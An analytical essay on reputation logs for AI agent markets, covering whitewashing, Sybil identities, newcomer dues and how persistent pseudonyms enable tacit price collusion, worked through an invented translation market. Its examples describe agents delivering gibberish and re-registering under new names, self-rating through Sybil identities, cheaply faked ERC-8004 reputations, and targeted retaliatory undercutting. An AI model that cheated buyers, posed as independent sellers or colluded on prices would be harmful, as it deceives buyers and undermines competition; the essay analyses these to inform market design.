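# Persistent pseudonyms in shared agent reputation logs: the cost of new identities and the risk of collusion

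## What a reputation log records and who can read it

A reputation log, such as eBay's seller ratings, is a shared record of how the members of a market have behaved in past dealings. Buyers read it before they trade with a stranger, and sellers treat buyers better because they know this. AI agents (programs, mostly built on large language models, that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision) now need similar records, because an agent that hires another over the internet often knows nothing about it. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for registries of AI agents, includes a registry where agents leave feedback on one another. Its contracts have been live on the Ethereum blockchain since January 2026, according to *AgentValve* (2026), a paper on payments by agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government,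 describes a registry that MIT's Project NANDA is assembling, which spans many institutions and scores agents on accuracy, timeliness and past incidents.

A reputation log deters cheating only if a bad record stays with whoever earned it. Online, the record is attached to a name, and a cheater can easily switch to a new one. Making names last would help prevent this, but it would also help sellers who want to collude, because competing sellers read the log too and could use lasting names to recognise one another.

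### Five sellers, three rounds

Take an invented market in which five AI agents sell translations of technical manuals. All jobs are alike, and five come up in each round. Doing one properly costs the seller $5 in computing. The buyer pays up front and afterwards enters a rating, good or bad. Everyone in the market can read the log, which looks like this after three rounds:

| Identifier | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
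|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 1 job at $10, good | 1 job at $10, good | 1 job at $10, good |
| Birch | 1 job at $10, good | 1 job at $10, good (buyer: Alder) | 1 job at $10, good |
| Cedar | 1 job at $10, good | 2 jobs at $8, both good | no sale |
| Dogwood | 1 job at $10, good | no sale | 2 jobs at $6, both good |
| Elm | 1 job at $10, good | 1 job at $10, bad | no sale |
| Fir | not yet registered | not yet registered | 1 job at $10, bad |

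Alder, Birch and the other names in the table are identifiers. The market records an agent's actions under an identifier, which in practice is usually a cryptographic key. Each identifier has an operator, the firm or person that controls the agent and receives the money. The log does not record operators, so a reader of the table could only guess at some of what happened.

In round 2, Elm's operator took $10, did no work and sent back gibberish. Elm got a bad rating, but the operator registered again as Fir, found a buyer who saw no bad rating, and did the same thing in round 3. Dropping an identifier with a bad record and returning under a new one is called whitewashing. The operator cleared $5, $10 and $10 over the three rounds, or $25 in all, while a seller like Alder who did the work each time cleared $15. If the operator had been stuck with the name Elm, and buyers had shunned it in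 round 3, the operator would have finished that round level with Alder at $15 and fallen $5 further behind in every round after that.

People were changing identities to escape bad reputations long before AI agents existed. In *Free-riding and whitewashing in peer-to-peer systems*, Feldman, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2004) used "whitewashing" to describe users leaving a system and rejoining under new identities to avoid penalties. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) described a woman who invented an eating disorder for an online support group. When the group found her out, she moved to a forum for survivors of sexual abuse, and then to others. They also noted that eBay kept a user's feedback attached through any official name change, but a user with a new email address could register again and leave the old comments behind.

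Birch's record has a different flaw. Its good rating in round 2 came from Alder, which belongs to the same operator, so the operator paid the $10 to itself. Alder and Birch are Sybil identities, which are identifiers that one operator runs at the same time and presents as independent. Agents that an operator openly runs together are not Sybil identities, because nobody is deceived. *The Sybil Attack* (John Douceur, 2002) introduced the term in discussing storage networks, where a system keeps copies of a file on several strangers' computers and loses the benefit if those computers are all the same machine.

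Cedar cut its price to $8, sold two jobs without cheating either buyer, and earned two good ratings. Dogwood sold nothing that round. In round 3 it quoted $6 to Cedar's two buyers and still quoted $10 to everyone else, and Cedar sold nothing. Cedar earned $5, $6 and $0 over the three rounds, $4 less than if it had stayed at $10.

### Four facts that a log may reveal

A reader might learn four separate things from a log like this:

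- Authorship: whether the same agent made two entries. Entries are linkable when a reader can tell that it did. Cedar's entries are linkable to one another. Elm's and Fir's are not, although they have the same author.
- The operator: which firm or person stands behind an identifier.
- Uniqueness: whether each operator has only one identifier.
- Terms: what each seller charged, and how much it sold.

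It is easy to run these together, and to suppose that a log without real names gives little away. Imagine that the translation market once had a column of registered company names, with Alder and Birch under two subsidiaries of one parent, and then deleted it. Elm's buyer no longer knows whom to sue, which is a real loss. Everything else is where it was. Cedar's three rounds still hang together and the $8 is still on view. Nobody could have told from the subsidiaries' names that Alder and Birch were one business, so uniqueness was an open question before and is an open question after. (A column of parent companies would have given the pair away, and deleting that would have covered their tracks. But a market can check for duplicates privately without printing anyone's name.)

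The identifiers that remain in the table are persistent pseudonyms, which their holders keep over time and which do not reveal the operator. Writing under a pseudonym is technically easy. Douceur observed that an identifier can be a short digest of a public key. The agent signs its entries with the matching secret key, so no one else can forge the signature, and anyone can check that two entries came from the same holder. The same computer can also generate a thousand keys.

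Uniqueness is the hard property to guarantee, and much of Douceur's paper is a proof of this. Suppose a market has no trusted authority and tests newcomers by making each identifier solve a computing puzzle. An operator with ρ times the computing power of the weakest honest member can then pass as at least ρ members. Unless all the tests happen at once, the operator can pass as any number of members by reusing the same machine. Letting members vouch for newcomers does not help much, because if admission takes q vouchers, an operator with q identifiers can admit as many more as it likes. Douceur concluded that only a central authority can guarantee that each participant has one identity, except under conditions that no large system could realistically meet.

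That authority need not publish anything about who people are. Friedman and Resnick proposed an intermediary that gives each person a single identifier per "arena", unrelated to their true identity. Each operator would then have one persistent pseudonym in each arena. Somebody still has to decide how wide an arena is. In their example, it could be eBay's Beanie Baby auctions, all of eBay, or every auction site. With a wider arena, a bad record affects its owner in more places, but others can also link more of the owner's activities, including some the owner has good reason to keep separate.

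### Why buyers and rivals want the same fact

Buyers don't need the operator's name, but they do need to know which seller earned each rating. A bad rating in round 2 helps a buyer in round 3 only if the buyer can tell that the seller now quoting a price is the one who earned it. Feldman and Chuang, in *The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms*, describe this requirement as two conditions, permanent identities and traceable actions. They showed that if new identities are free, a strategy of repaying good with good and bad with bad breaks down against players who change identity after every encounter. Buyers then fall back on distrusting every unknown name, so honest newcomers lose out because of dishonest ones. Friedman and Resnick proved that some loss of this sort is unavoidable when changing names is free.

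Makridis (2026), in *Verified pseudonymity as governance technology*, models online communities in which conduct can improve without public naming when sanctions attach to a lasting pseudonym and the user has future access or standing to lose. This seems right for a discussion forum, but in a market where sellers compete on price, lasting pseudonyms can also help them collude.

Collusion means that sellers hold prices above the competitive level by each holding back from undercutting the others. It is explicit when they agree on this through some contact, direct or indirect, and tacit when each merely watches the others and responds, with no agreement at all. The law has traditionally treated the two very differently: as the Kluwer Competition Law Blog (2017) explains, a finding of an illegal agreement needs some proof of contact, and tacit collusion normally falls outside antitrust law.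 (Writers on reputation systems use the word for something else again, a group whose members inflate one another's ratings, as in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026).)

The $10 that all five translators charged in round 1 could have come about either way, and the log would look the same. But anyone who wants to keep the price at $10 has to find out who charged less. The OECD's background note *Information Sharing in Competition Policy* (2026) lists monitoring and credible punishment among the things colluding firms need, and says that firm-specific data make rivals' conduct easier to identify than genuine aggregates do. The European Union's *Information Sharing in Competition Policy* (2026), written for the same meeting, likewise ranks information that identifies the firm behind it as riskier than figures that readers can't easily attribute.

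Dogwood's operator can do this without knowing Cedar's company name. It only needs to see that one seller took two jobs at $8, which buyers those jobs were for, and that the same seller is quoting to those buyers in the next round. Rival identification is the ability to tell which competitor took an action and to recognise that competitor later. It makes targeted punishment possible, meaning Dogwood can retaliate against one seller instead of cutting its price to everybody and starting a general price war. Dogwood finds Cedar through the same entries that let buyers avoid Elm, so a rule that made them unlinkable would protect Cedar but also give Elm a fresh start every morning.

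An open price record may weaken competition. The OECD note describes a case in which Denmark made public the prices that individual firms charged for ready-mixed concrete in three regions, expecting buyers to shop around. Average prices of the reported grades rose by 15–20% within a year. The economists who studied the case thought publication had probably weakened competition, and Denmark dropped the requirement. Because the data identified the firms along with their prices, we cannot tell from this case how much pseudonyms would have helped.

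The log could hide the terms of each sale and keep the ratings, but it would still reveal some information. Without the price column, Dogwood's operator still knows that it lost a sale in round 2 and can see that Cedar collected two ratings. Closing the log to sellers would be even less effective in a market like this, because the operator of a selling agent can register a buying agent and read the log through it.

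### Names for software, and three remedies

None of this is unique to AI, but software agents make the naming problem much worse. A human seller who wants ten accounts has to run all ten, but Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, point out that an operator can automate the creation, running and coordination of many software identities. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) puts the marginal cost of duplicating an agent's capabilities at close to zero, and adds that existing proofs of personhood, which tie an account to a human body or a web of acquaintances, do not carry over to agents. Reid and colleagues write that without any identity system, an agent can defect and then present itself as a different agent at the next encounter.

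The security firm Wiz found 1.5 million registered agents and 17,000 human owners, or 88 agents per owner, in the database of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that was briefly famous in early 2026. Wiz also reported that anyone could register millions more agents with a simple loop (*Hacking Moltbook*). The ratio is evidence that identifiers are easy to create, but not of fraud, since an owner with 88 agents may have hidden nothing. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found that a single feedback record is enough to fabricate a reputation on the ERC-8004 registries, and that it costs between a quarter of a cent and about six cents, depending on the blockchain.

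A program can easily compare thousands of log entries for signs of a price cut, a task that would be tedious for a sales manager. In 2017, an OECD roundtable had already heard that firms could program algorithms to monitor the market and automatically punish firms that deviated from collusion.

Three remedies for cheap identifiers come up often. An entry fee is a nonrefundable payment that the operator makes for each new identifier. An identity bond is a deposit on an identifier, which the operator recovers after good conduct and forfeits after proven misconduct. An unlinkable credential cryptographically proves a fact about its holder, such as that it has no unpaid penalties, without letting anyone match the proof to the holder's other uses of the credential. For each remedy, Elm's buyer wants to know whether it stops whitewashing, and Cedar wants to know what rivals learn from it.

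## Theory: what free name changes cost

When new names are free, whitewashers like Elm's operator cause others to distrust honest newcomers. Friedman and Resnick worked out how much of this harm is unavoidable, using a model simple enough to follow by hand.

### A game with disposable names

The model has M active players. Each round pairs them at random, and each player either cooperates or defects without knowing what the partner will do. If both cooperate, each gets 1. If both defect, each gets 0. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other loses 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma because a player always gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, but each defection lowers the pair's total by 1. The average payoff per round therefore ranges from 0, when everyone defects, to 1, when everyone cooperates.

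At the end of each round, a share α of the players leaves for reasons outside the game, and as many new players arrive. With α = 0.1, a player stays for ten rounds on average. A public history shows which identifiers met in every earlier round and what each did. Before any round, a player may take a new identifier for free, and nobody can tell that player from a true newcomer. With a small probability ε, a player does the opposite of what it intended by mistake.

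If names are fixed, the players can punish offenders individually. Everyone cooperates, except with a player who broke the rule in the previous round. A player who defects gains 1 now and loses 2 in the next round, when its partner defects on it. At α = 0.1 it has a 90% chance of still being in the game, so the expected loss is 1.8, which is more than the gain. Mistakes do little damage because each one gets only one player punished for one round, and the average payoff stays at or above 1 − 2ε.

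Free names ruin this arrangement. The offender takes its extra 1, changes its name, and meets a partner who cooperates with newcomers.

Punishing everyone avoids the problem in principle. Suppose all players defect forever once anyone has defected. Changing names then doesn't help a defector escape punishment, and if nobody ever makes a mistake, everyone cooperates and newcomers are welcome. But a single mistake ends cooperation for good. Limiting the punishment to a few rounds fails in a large market for a similar reason. If 10,000 players each make a mistake once in a thousand moves, an average round has ten mistakes, and only about one round in 22,000 has none. The players would spend nearly all their time punishing. A vandal could also trigger the punishment on purpose, and Friedman and Resnick doubted that every player would resist doing so.

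### Paying your dues

Friedman and Resnick call the strategy that survives "paying your dues". Two veterans in good standing cooperate with each other, and so do two newcomers. When a veteran meets a newcomer, the newcomer cooperates and the veteran sometimes defects, gaining 2 while the newcomer loses 1. A random signal that everyone sees at the start of each round determines whether veterans defect against newcomers in that round. A veteran who defects when the signal calls for it stays in good standing. Anyone who breaks the rule can expect only defection under the old name, and does best to start again as a newcomer.

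How often must veterans collect? Call the frequency q. A player who cheats gains 1 and, with probability 1 − α, is still around in the next round, now as a newcomer. It then meets a veteran with probability 1 − α, and loses 2 if dues are payable. Otherwise it meets another newcomer, and misses the extra 1 that it would have collected as a veteran. The expected loss is q(1 − α)[2(1 − α) + α], or q(1 − α)(2 − α). Cheating stops paying when this reaches 1, so the lowest sufficient frequency is

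q = 1 / [(1 − α)(2 − α)].

These figures, like the formula, ignore the small corrections for mistakes and for a finite number of players.

| Share of players replaced each round (α) | Average stay in rounds | How often a veteran demands dues from a newcomer | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 51% | 0.995 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 58% | 0.947 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 69% | 0.889 |

The last column comes from counting defections. A given player is a veteran facing a newcomer with probability α(1 − α), and each time the veteran defects to collect dues, the pair's total payoff falls by 1. Multiplying α(1 − α) by q gives an average loss of α/(2 − α) per player per round, which leaves an average payoff of 1 − α/(2 − α).

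A newcomer at α = 0.1 can expect about −0.05 from its first round, where a trusted player would get 1. It later recovers about half of the shortfall by collecting dues from others, so its net loss over its whole stay is 0.53, out of the 10 that full cooperation would have brought. At α = 0.2 the net loss is nearly the same, 0.56, but out of a total of 5. Higher turnover increases the overall loss mainly because there are more newcomers who owe dues.

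In real markets, the dues take other forms. Friedman and Resnick mention eBay sellers who wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear before posting the goods, and online trades of Magic cards in which the trader without a reputation has to send the card first. New sellers may also have to accept lower prices.

In the translation market, we can work out how much lower. Suppose that a tenth of the sellers leave after each round. Cheating saves a seller the $5 cost of the work. A cheat who returns under a new name has to sell its next job at the newcomers' price p instead of $10, and so gives up 10 − p. With a 90% chance of returning at all, cheating stops paying once 0.9 × (10 − p) is at least 5, which means a price of about $4.44 or less. That is below cost. An honest newcomer loses 56 cents on its first job and makes up for it with the second, while a seller that only ever wanted to do one job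 stays away. (A discount does less harm than the defections in the model, because the buyer gains what the seller gives up.)

### Why no other rule does much better

Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large market no cleverer rule can do much to spare honest newcomers. Their theorem concerns equilibria, meaning sets of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. They define the "stable value" as the best average payoff that any equilibrium can reach when mistakes are very rare but the market is so large that some still happen in every round. The stable value is 1 with fixed names. With free names and α below 0.3, it is exactly 1 − α/(2 − α), which the dues strategy achieves.

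The proof requires that a veteran do better on average by keeping its name than by returning under a new one, by enough to cancel the gain from cheating. A small market can meet this requirement and still spare most innocent newcomers, by penalizing newcomers only after a round in which somebody cheated. Ten players who each slip once in a thousand moves get through 99 rounds in 100 without a mistake, so they could nearly always trust newcomers. With 10,000 players and ten slips in a typical round, one more defection barely changes the odds of any particular total, so the treatment of newcomers in the next round can't depend much on whether one player cheated. A returning cheat will therefore be treated about as well as any other newcomer, and newcomers have to be treated poorly to deter cheating.

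The second idea is that a veteran's defection against a newcomer creates the gap with the smallest total loss. The newcomer loses 2 and the veteran gains 1, so the pair loses 1. If two newcomers defect on each other instead, they lose 2 between them and no veteran gains. Friedman and Resnick conclude that slow starts, in which newcomers deal only in small stakes until they have a record, are less efficient than arrangements that transfer something from newcomers to established members. A market designer might still prefer a slow start for other reasons, such as limiting how much a buyer can lose.

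### What the theorem takes for granted

Friedman and Resnick assume that every player can see the complete and accurate history of the game. They say they assume completeness mostly for convenience, since the strategies need far less information. To apply the dues rule, a player only has to know whether its partner's identifier is new, in good standing or in bad standing. A trusted record keeper could publish that label and keep the rest of the history from rival sellers.

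Accurate histories are harder to do without. In most markets the history consists of what participants choose to report. eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar, had to urge users to leave negative feedback when it was deserved, because they apparently held back for fear of getting some in return. Friedman and Resnick left the reliability of reports out of their analysis.

Players in the model also don't choose when to leave or know in advance that they are about to leave. An operator that has decided to shut down its agent after the current job faces no future dues, so it can cheat without penalty. Friedman and Resnick point to a model by the economist Tadelis in which owners can privately sell their names when they leave, which gives them a reason to protect the names' reputations until then.

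A related danger is that a player builds up a good name in order to exploit it. Feldman, Lai and colleagues (2004), in *Robust Incentive Techniques for Peer-to-Peer Networks*, simulated a file-sharing network. The recipient of a download gained 7 points and the provider lost 1, and users tended to switch to whatever strategy had been scoring well. When the network kept records forever, cooperation lasted for about 600 rounds, until one cooperative user stopped sharing and relied on its reputation to keep downloading. Others copied it, and cooperation eventually collapsed. Records that covered only recent behaviour exposed such users quickly, and cooperation stayed high.

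The payoffs in the model are also the same for every player. Friedman and Resnick note that if some players have more to gain than others, the best level of dues keeps out some honest players and still fails to deter some cheats.

### How to treat strangers

Theorists pursued these questions in file-sharing networks because users there came and went quickly and often took files without offering any. In their paper on free-riding and whitewashing, Feldman and colleagues gave each user a level of generosity and assumed that users contribute if that level exceeds the current cost of contributing. Feldman and Chuang explain in *Overcoming Free-Riding Behavior in Peer-to-Peer Systems* that this cost is the inverse of the share of users who contribute, so each user who stops raises it for the rest.

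If average generosity falls below a certain level, the system collapses and nobody contributes. For example, if generosity is spread evenly between 0 and some maximum, this happens when the maximum is below 4. At a maximum of 4, half of the users can sustain contributions at a cost of 2 each. The share rises to 72% at a maximum of 5 and 85% at 8.

A network that falls short needs to penalise free-riders, for example with slower service. If free-riders can change their names, it has to penalise all newcomers too. Feldman and colleagues found that this hurts performance significantly only when turnover is high. The table above agrees, with a loss of 0.5% when 1% of players leave each round and 11% when 20% do. Penalising all newcomers is therefore worthwhile when free-riding would otherwise do serious damage and most users stay after the penalty ends.

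Turnover here has to be measured in dealings per name, because hours or days can mislead. If a name lasts an hour but completes a thousand trades, its holder has plenty of chances to recover the dues. An AI agent that exists for a single task has none, unless its operator reuses the identifier for the next agent.

The penalty could perhaps adjust to how recent strangers have behaved. Feldman, Lai and colleagues simulated three policies toward strangers in a population where cheats changed identity after every transaction. Always helping strangers destroyed cooperation. Always refusing them worked if users shared their records, but not if each user relied on its own memory, because then nobody could earn a first good mark. Even with shared records, refusal failed when the population started without any users who helped unconditionally. The third policy was to help a stranger with a probability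 equal to the ratio of services that recent strangers had provided to those they had consumed. With shared records, this did as well as refusal when up to about 10% of the population left each round, and slightly worse when more left. It worked much better than refusal when users had only their own memories.

Strangers in the simulation are penalized only when other strangers misbehave, which looks like the escape that Friedman and Resnick ruled out. Their theorem still seems the safer guide to what would happen, because it covers large markets and players who look for any profitable deviation, whereas the simulation had 100 users by default, who copied strategies that had already done well. In a large market, once most strangers are honest and others welcome them again, a single whitewasher can exploit that welcome without noticeably changing the ratio. A firm that runs agents for profit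 can be expected to look for that opening.

A more pessimistic result comes from an evolutionary model by Feldman and Chuang, in which strategies with higher payoffs become more common. Each round pairs a donor with a recipient. Helping lowers the donor's payoff by c and raises the recipient's by a larger amount, b. Donors who help get a good mark, and donors who refuse get a bad one. "Discriminators" help anyone with a good mark, and help strangers with probability p. Whitewashers never help and always appear as strangers. If half of each group starts with good marks, discriminators can win only when p is below one half, and even then they may still lose. Once the whitewashers have gone, the average payoff is p(b − c)/2, compared with (b − c)/2 if everybody always helped. A p low enough to beat the whitewashers therefore leaves the discriminators with less than half the payoff of universal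 helping. If everyone starts with a good mark instead, discriminators can sometimes win with p above one half.

Losing more than half is much worse than Friedman and Resnick's 5%. The marks probably explain much of the difference. In the evolutionary model, a donor who turns away a stranger gets the same bad mark as one who turns away a member in good standing. Other discriminators may then refuse to help that donor, so bad marks spread among well-meaning players. The dues strategy avoids this because a veteran can treat a newcomer badly without losing its own standing. Whoever keeps the marks therefore has to know both what the donor did and the partner's standing at the time.

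Many reputation systems rate members on a scale, so their policy toward strangers is the score they give a newcomer. *Social Norms for Online Communities* (2011) calls a set of rules whitewash-proof if no member, at any score, would gain more from moving to the starting score than a new name costs. In its examples with scores from 0 to 3, a higher starting score raised both welfare and the temptation to change names. *Peer-to-Peer Multimedia Sharing based on Social Norms* (2011) recommends the highest starting score that keeps the rules whitewash-proof. If new names are free, a newcomer under such rules can expect no better future than the member with the worst record.

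### Several names at once

Players in the 2001 model can change names but never hold two at once. *Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Friedman, Resnick and Sami, 2011) treats phantom feedback from Sybil identities as a separate threat from whitewashing.

Spare names alone don't defeat newcomer dues. An operator could put ten identifiers through their bad first rounds, then cheat under each in turn and abandon it, but it would still have paid dues on every one. The problem arises when an operator can pay the dues to itself. Random matching makes this impossible in the model. Where buyers choose their sellers, however, an operator can have an established agent hire its newcomer, much as Alder hired Birch, so that the newcomer escapes its dues while genuine newcomers still pay in full.

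Fake ratings can also make the log unreliable. Feldman, Lai and colleagues let the cheats in their simulation claim, each time they met, that they had received 100 services from each other. When everyone took the shared history at face value, cooperation failed at every population size. They then had each user calculate reputations from its own position, so that a seller's standing with a buyer depended on how much service had flowed from the seller to the buyer, directly or through a chain of other users. Each chain counted only as much as its smallest link. Cheats who had never served anyone outside their ring had zero standing with an outside buyer, however much service they reported among themselves, because no chain connected them to the buyer. With this method, cooperation survived even when a third of the population colluded. Cheats can get around it by using a mole, an identifier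 that provides real service to outsiders and then vouches for the cheats, though somebody has to spend the resources to provide that service.

A theorem by Cheng and Friedman, which Feldman and Chuang summarise, suggests that some such approach is necessary. No scoring method can prevent manipulation through Sybil identities if it uses only the pattern and size of the ratings, with no trusted starting point. A public score that is the same for every reader and based only on ratings is therefore always open to manipulation. Methods that calculate each score from a fixed participant's position can prevent it under certain conditions.

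Personal scores also have drawbacks. A new buyer, whom nobody has served yet, has no chains to follow and so can't tell a good seller from a bad one. The calculation also needs a log of who served whom, which Dogwood used to find Cedar's buyers in the translation market.

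## Theory: what colluding sellers must know about one another

When sellers collude to keep prices high, each would earn more by secretly undercutting the rest, so collusion lasts only if the others would notice and respond. Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, treated this as a problem of information. Colluding sellers have to agree on prices, detect secret cuts and make those cuts unprofitable. Stigler argued that if they detect cuts slowly or miss many of them, they can hold prices only a little above the competitive level, where cheating gains little.

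### How rivals notice a price cut

A seller that cuts its price has to tell the buyer, and the news may spread. Suppose rivals have a 1% chance of hearing about any one discount. If the seller gives it to 100 buyers, rivals have a 63% chance of hearing about at least one. Stigler therefore expected collusion to work better against many small buyers than against a few large ones. Buyers' reports are poor evidence, because some buyers keep quiet to protect a discount and others invent one to get a better offer. A more reliable sign of a discount is that a seller wins customers it would not otherwise have won.

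Customers also move for no particular reason. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly (2010)* compares the cartel's task to judging whether a die is fair. A player who expects to lose 30% of rounds has about an 8% chance of losing at least 20 out of 50 through bad luck, and about a 2% chance of losing at least 40 out of 100. Losing 400 out of 1,000 is practically impossible. The evidence builds up only because the player knows it was the same die throughout. In the same way, rivals can add up small suspicions about a seller only if they can recognise it from one sale to the next.

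Colluding sellers can also pool their information to detect cheating. Stigler's example has ten sellers and 100 buyers, 90% of whom normally stay with their supplier. A cheat can raise its sales by about 50% before any rival, working alone, has grounds for suspicion. If the other nine sellers pool their information, that limit falls to about 29%. Pooled information is less reliable when the cheat is one of the sellers contributing to it.

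A shared log pools this information automatically. Stigler's "ideal instrument" for detecting price cuts was a government tender in which officials open sealed bids in public and identify each bidder and price. The translators' log is close to this, since it shows a price beside every identifier. Cedar could hide a price cut by entering $10 and privately refunding $2, but its rivals would still see the extra sale. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007) studied markets like this, where prices are private but everyone knows how much each firm sells.

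### How patient the sellers must be

Whether a seller sticks to the high price depends on how it weighs future profits against a quick gain. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, derive the standard condition for n identical sellers who share a total profit of π in each round. Let δ be the weight that a seller puts on the next round's profit, so that $1 next round is worth δ dollars now. A seller who keeps to the price forever expects

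(π/n)(1 + δ + δ² + …) = π / [n(1 − δ)].

A seller who undercuts slightly takes the whole market and earns almost π once. After that everyone charges cost forever, which game theorists call grim punishment, and nobody earns anything. Keeping to the price is therefore at least as good when π / [n(1 − δ)] ≥ π, or

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

With five translators, the threshold for δ is 0.8. Each earns $5 a round at the $10 price, but one who quotes $9.99 could take all five jobs and earn nearly $25. At δ = 0.9, keeping to the $10 price is worth $50, so undercutting doesn't pay. At δ = 0.7, keeping to it is worth less than $17, so the arrangement collapses.

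Ivaldi and colleagues also express the condition as an interest rate. Five sellers can collude as long as interest is no higher than 25% per round. AI agents may trade many times a day, so interest per round will hardly ever be high enough to prevent collusion. The chance that a seller leaves the market matters more. If a tenth of sellers leave after each round, δ is about 0.9, and as many as ten sellers could sustain the collusive price. The condition shows only that collusion could last. Ivaldi and colleagues point out that theory is of little help in predicting whether an industry will start colluding, or at what price.

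The derivation also assumes that rivals discover every price cut at once. *Information Exchange, Market Transparency and Dynamic Oligopoly* (Overgaard and Møllgaard, 2005) relaxes this assumption. If rivals detect a cut with probability f, the paper's threshold for n sellers is (n − 1)/(n − 1 + f). For five sellers, it rises from 0.8 when rivals detect every cut to 0.89 when they detect half, and to 0.98 when they detect one in ten.

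Delay has a similar effect, because the cheat keeps its gains for longer. With five sellers, the threshold is 0.89 if the others learn of a price cut one round late and 0.93 if they learn two rounds late, so a cartel with δ = 0.9 would survive the shorter delay but not the longer one. This suggests that a market could publish ratings immediately and prices later. However, the delay would have to last for several dealings, and it would achieve little if sellers could infer a cut from their own lost sales.

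### Punishing everyone or one seller

A cartel can deter cheating without finding out who cheated. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models firms that see the market price but not one another's output. The firms agree on a trigger price and restrict output as long as the market price stays above it. When the price falls below it, they all compete normally for a fixed number of periods and then restrict output again.

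Weak demand can also push the price below the trigger. In the model's equilibrium, weak demand is the only cause, because the threat of a price war deters every firm from cheating. The firms know that nobody cheated, but they start a price war anyway, because cheating would be profitable if low prices had no consequences.

Ivaldi and colleagues show how much profit these wars cost in a simpler model, with two sellers who see only their own sales. In some rounds demand disappears, and a seller with no customers can't tell whether that is why or the other seller has undercut it. Either way, both then price at cost for a while. If demand disappears in one round out of five and δ is 0.9, two-round wars are just long enough to deter cheating. Wars of that length cost the sellers about a quarter of the profit they could make if they saw each other's prices.

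Green and Porter assume that firms sell an identical product and choose only how much to produce, so firms cannot single out a suspect for punishment. Their model excludes markets where firms have accurate, current figures on one another's market shares, or where sales are few and publicly announced. A log that lists sales by identifier can create those conditions.

Real firms sometimes single out a rival. Ivaldi and colleagues mention a European case in which shipping companies allegedly chartered "fighting ships" to compete head to head with one competitor's vessels. Dogwood did something similar in the translation market. In round 3 it made a $2 profit from two jobs at $6, when one job at $10 would have made it $5, so it gave up $3 to deprive Cedar of $5. If all five sellers had cut their price to $6, each would have lost $4, including the four who had never undercut anyone.

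Cedar's price cut in round 2 earned it only $1 extra. With a $5 penalty in the next round and a discount factor of δ = 0.9, such a cut is profitable only if the chance that Cedar's rivals identify and punish it is less than about 22%.

The threat also has to be credible, meaning the punisher must want to carry it out. Dogwood's $3 is well spent if it stops Cedar from taking another $5 sale. Dorner (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion*, suggests that a seller who gives up profit to hurt a rival also gives an antitrust authority a better reason to suspect collusion than one who matches a rival's low price because that is the most profitable response. The second seller may simply be competing.

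Dogwood can carry out this kind of punishment against a persistent pseudonym, without a company name.

### The same log at four levels of disclosure

None of these economists considered a reputation log whose designer can choose how long names last. The following comparison applies their models to the translation market and is an inference, not a published result.

| What the log publishes | What Dogwood learns about round 2 | How Dogwood can respond | What buyers can do about Elm |
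|---|---|---|---|
| Operators' real names | Cedar's operator sold two jobs at $8 | Undercut Cedar here, or its operator in other markets | Avoid the operator under any identifier |
| Persistent pseudonyms | Cedar sold two jobs at $8 | Undercut Cedar in this market | Avoid Elm, but not Fir |
| Fresh names each round | Some seller sold two jobs at $8 | Cut prices to everyone, or to that seller's buyers if the log names them | Nothing after the round ends |
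| Totals only | Five jobs sold at an average of $9.20, with one bad rating | Cut prices to everyone | Nothing |

Real names would help buyers more than they would help a cartel that operates only in this market. Buyers would learn that Fir is Elm's successor, whereas Dogwood can already punish Cedar without knowing who operates it. But real names would also make it easier for operators to retaliate in other markets where they meet and to contact each other directly. Limiting each operator to one pseudonym per market, as Friedman and Resnick proposed, would also stop Elm from returning as Fir.

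Fresh names would stop Dogwood from recognising Cedar, but if the log shows the buyers, Dogwood could still offer $6 to the two who paid $8. If those buyers usually return to the same seller, the offer would hurt Cedar even though Dogwood never found out which seller it was. Stigler expected collusion to be weak where the important buyers keep changing, as in construction, and a log that hides buyers might have a similar effect. Hiding the buyers would not stop Elm from getting its fresh start.

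From totals alone, Dogwood can see that the average price fell from $10 to $9.20. One seller might have sold two jobs at $8 or one at $6, or all five sellers might have cut their prices slightly. Overgaard and Møllgaard consider aggregated figures mostly harmless, but warn that they conceal little when there are only two or three firms. With two sellers, each can subtract its own sales from the total to find the other's. From the same totals, buyers learn that four of the five jobs went well, but not which seller to avoid.

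### When a cartel member can take another name

Cheap identifiers can also undermine a cartel. Suppose that Cedar keeps quoting $10 while its operator registers a new agent, Gorse, and sells translations through it at $8. Dogwood can undercut Gorse, but that doesn't reduce Cedar's sales, and the operator can replace Gorse at any time. The cartel then faces the same whitewashing problem as buyers. To deter hidden undercutting, its members would have to respond to every low-priced newcomer, which would bring back general price wars.

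Newcomer dues would cost Gorse only the 56 cents worked out earlier. It could then make a $3 profit on each job at $8, so the dues would delay the undercutting but not prevent it. A large entry fee would be a greater barrier.

Genuine outsiders can enter just as easily. Ivaldi and colleagues model two colluding sellers facing possible entry. In each future round, an entrant appears with probability μ and sells at cost. The two sellers therefore expect less profit from staying in the cartel and have less to lose from a price war, so the threshold for collusion rises from 1/2 to 1/(2 − μ). For five sellers, the same reasoning gives 4/(5 − μ). A 50% chance of entry raises their threshold from 0.8 to 0.89, and the threshold approaches 1 as entry becomes certain.

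This assumes that entrants compete. An entrant might prefer to join the cartel and charge $10, which would raise the threshold only to 0.83, the figure for six sellers. New agents may also pose little threat to the cartel if they can't find customers until they have a record, even if registration is cheap.

Extra names can also harm buyers by letting one operator pose as several competitors. A buyer who asks Alder and Birch for quotes gets both from the same business. If one operator ran all five translators, it could charge $10 without agreeing on a price with anyone, and the log would appear to show five sellers.

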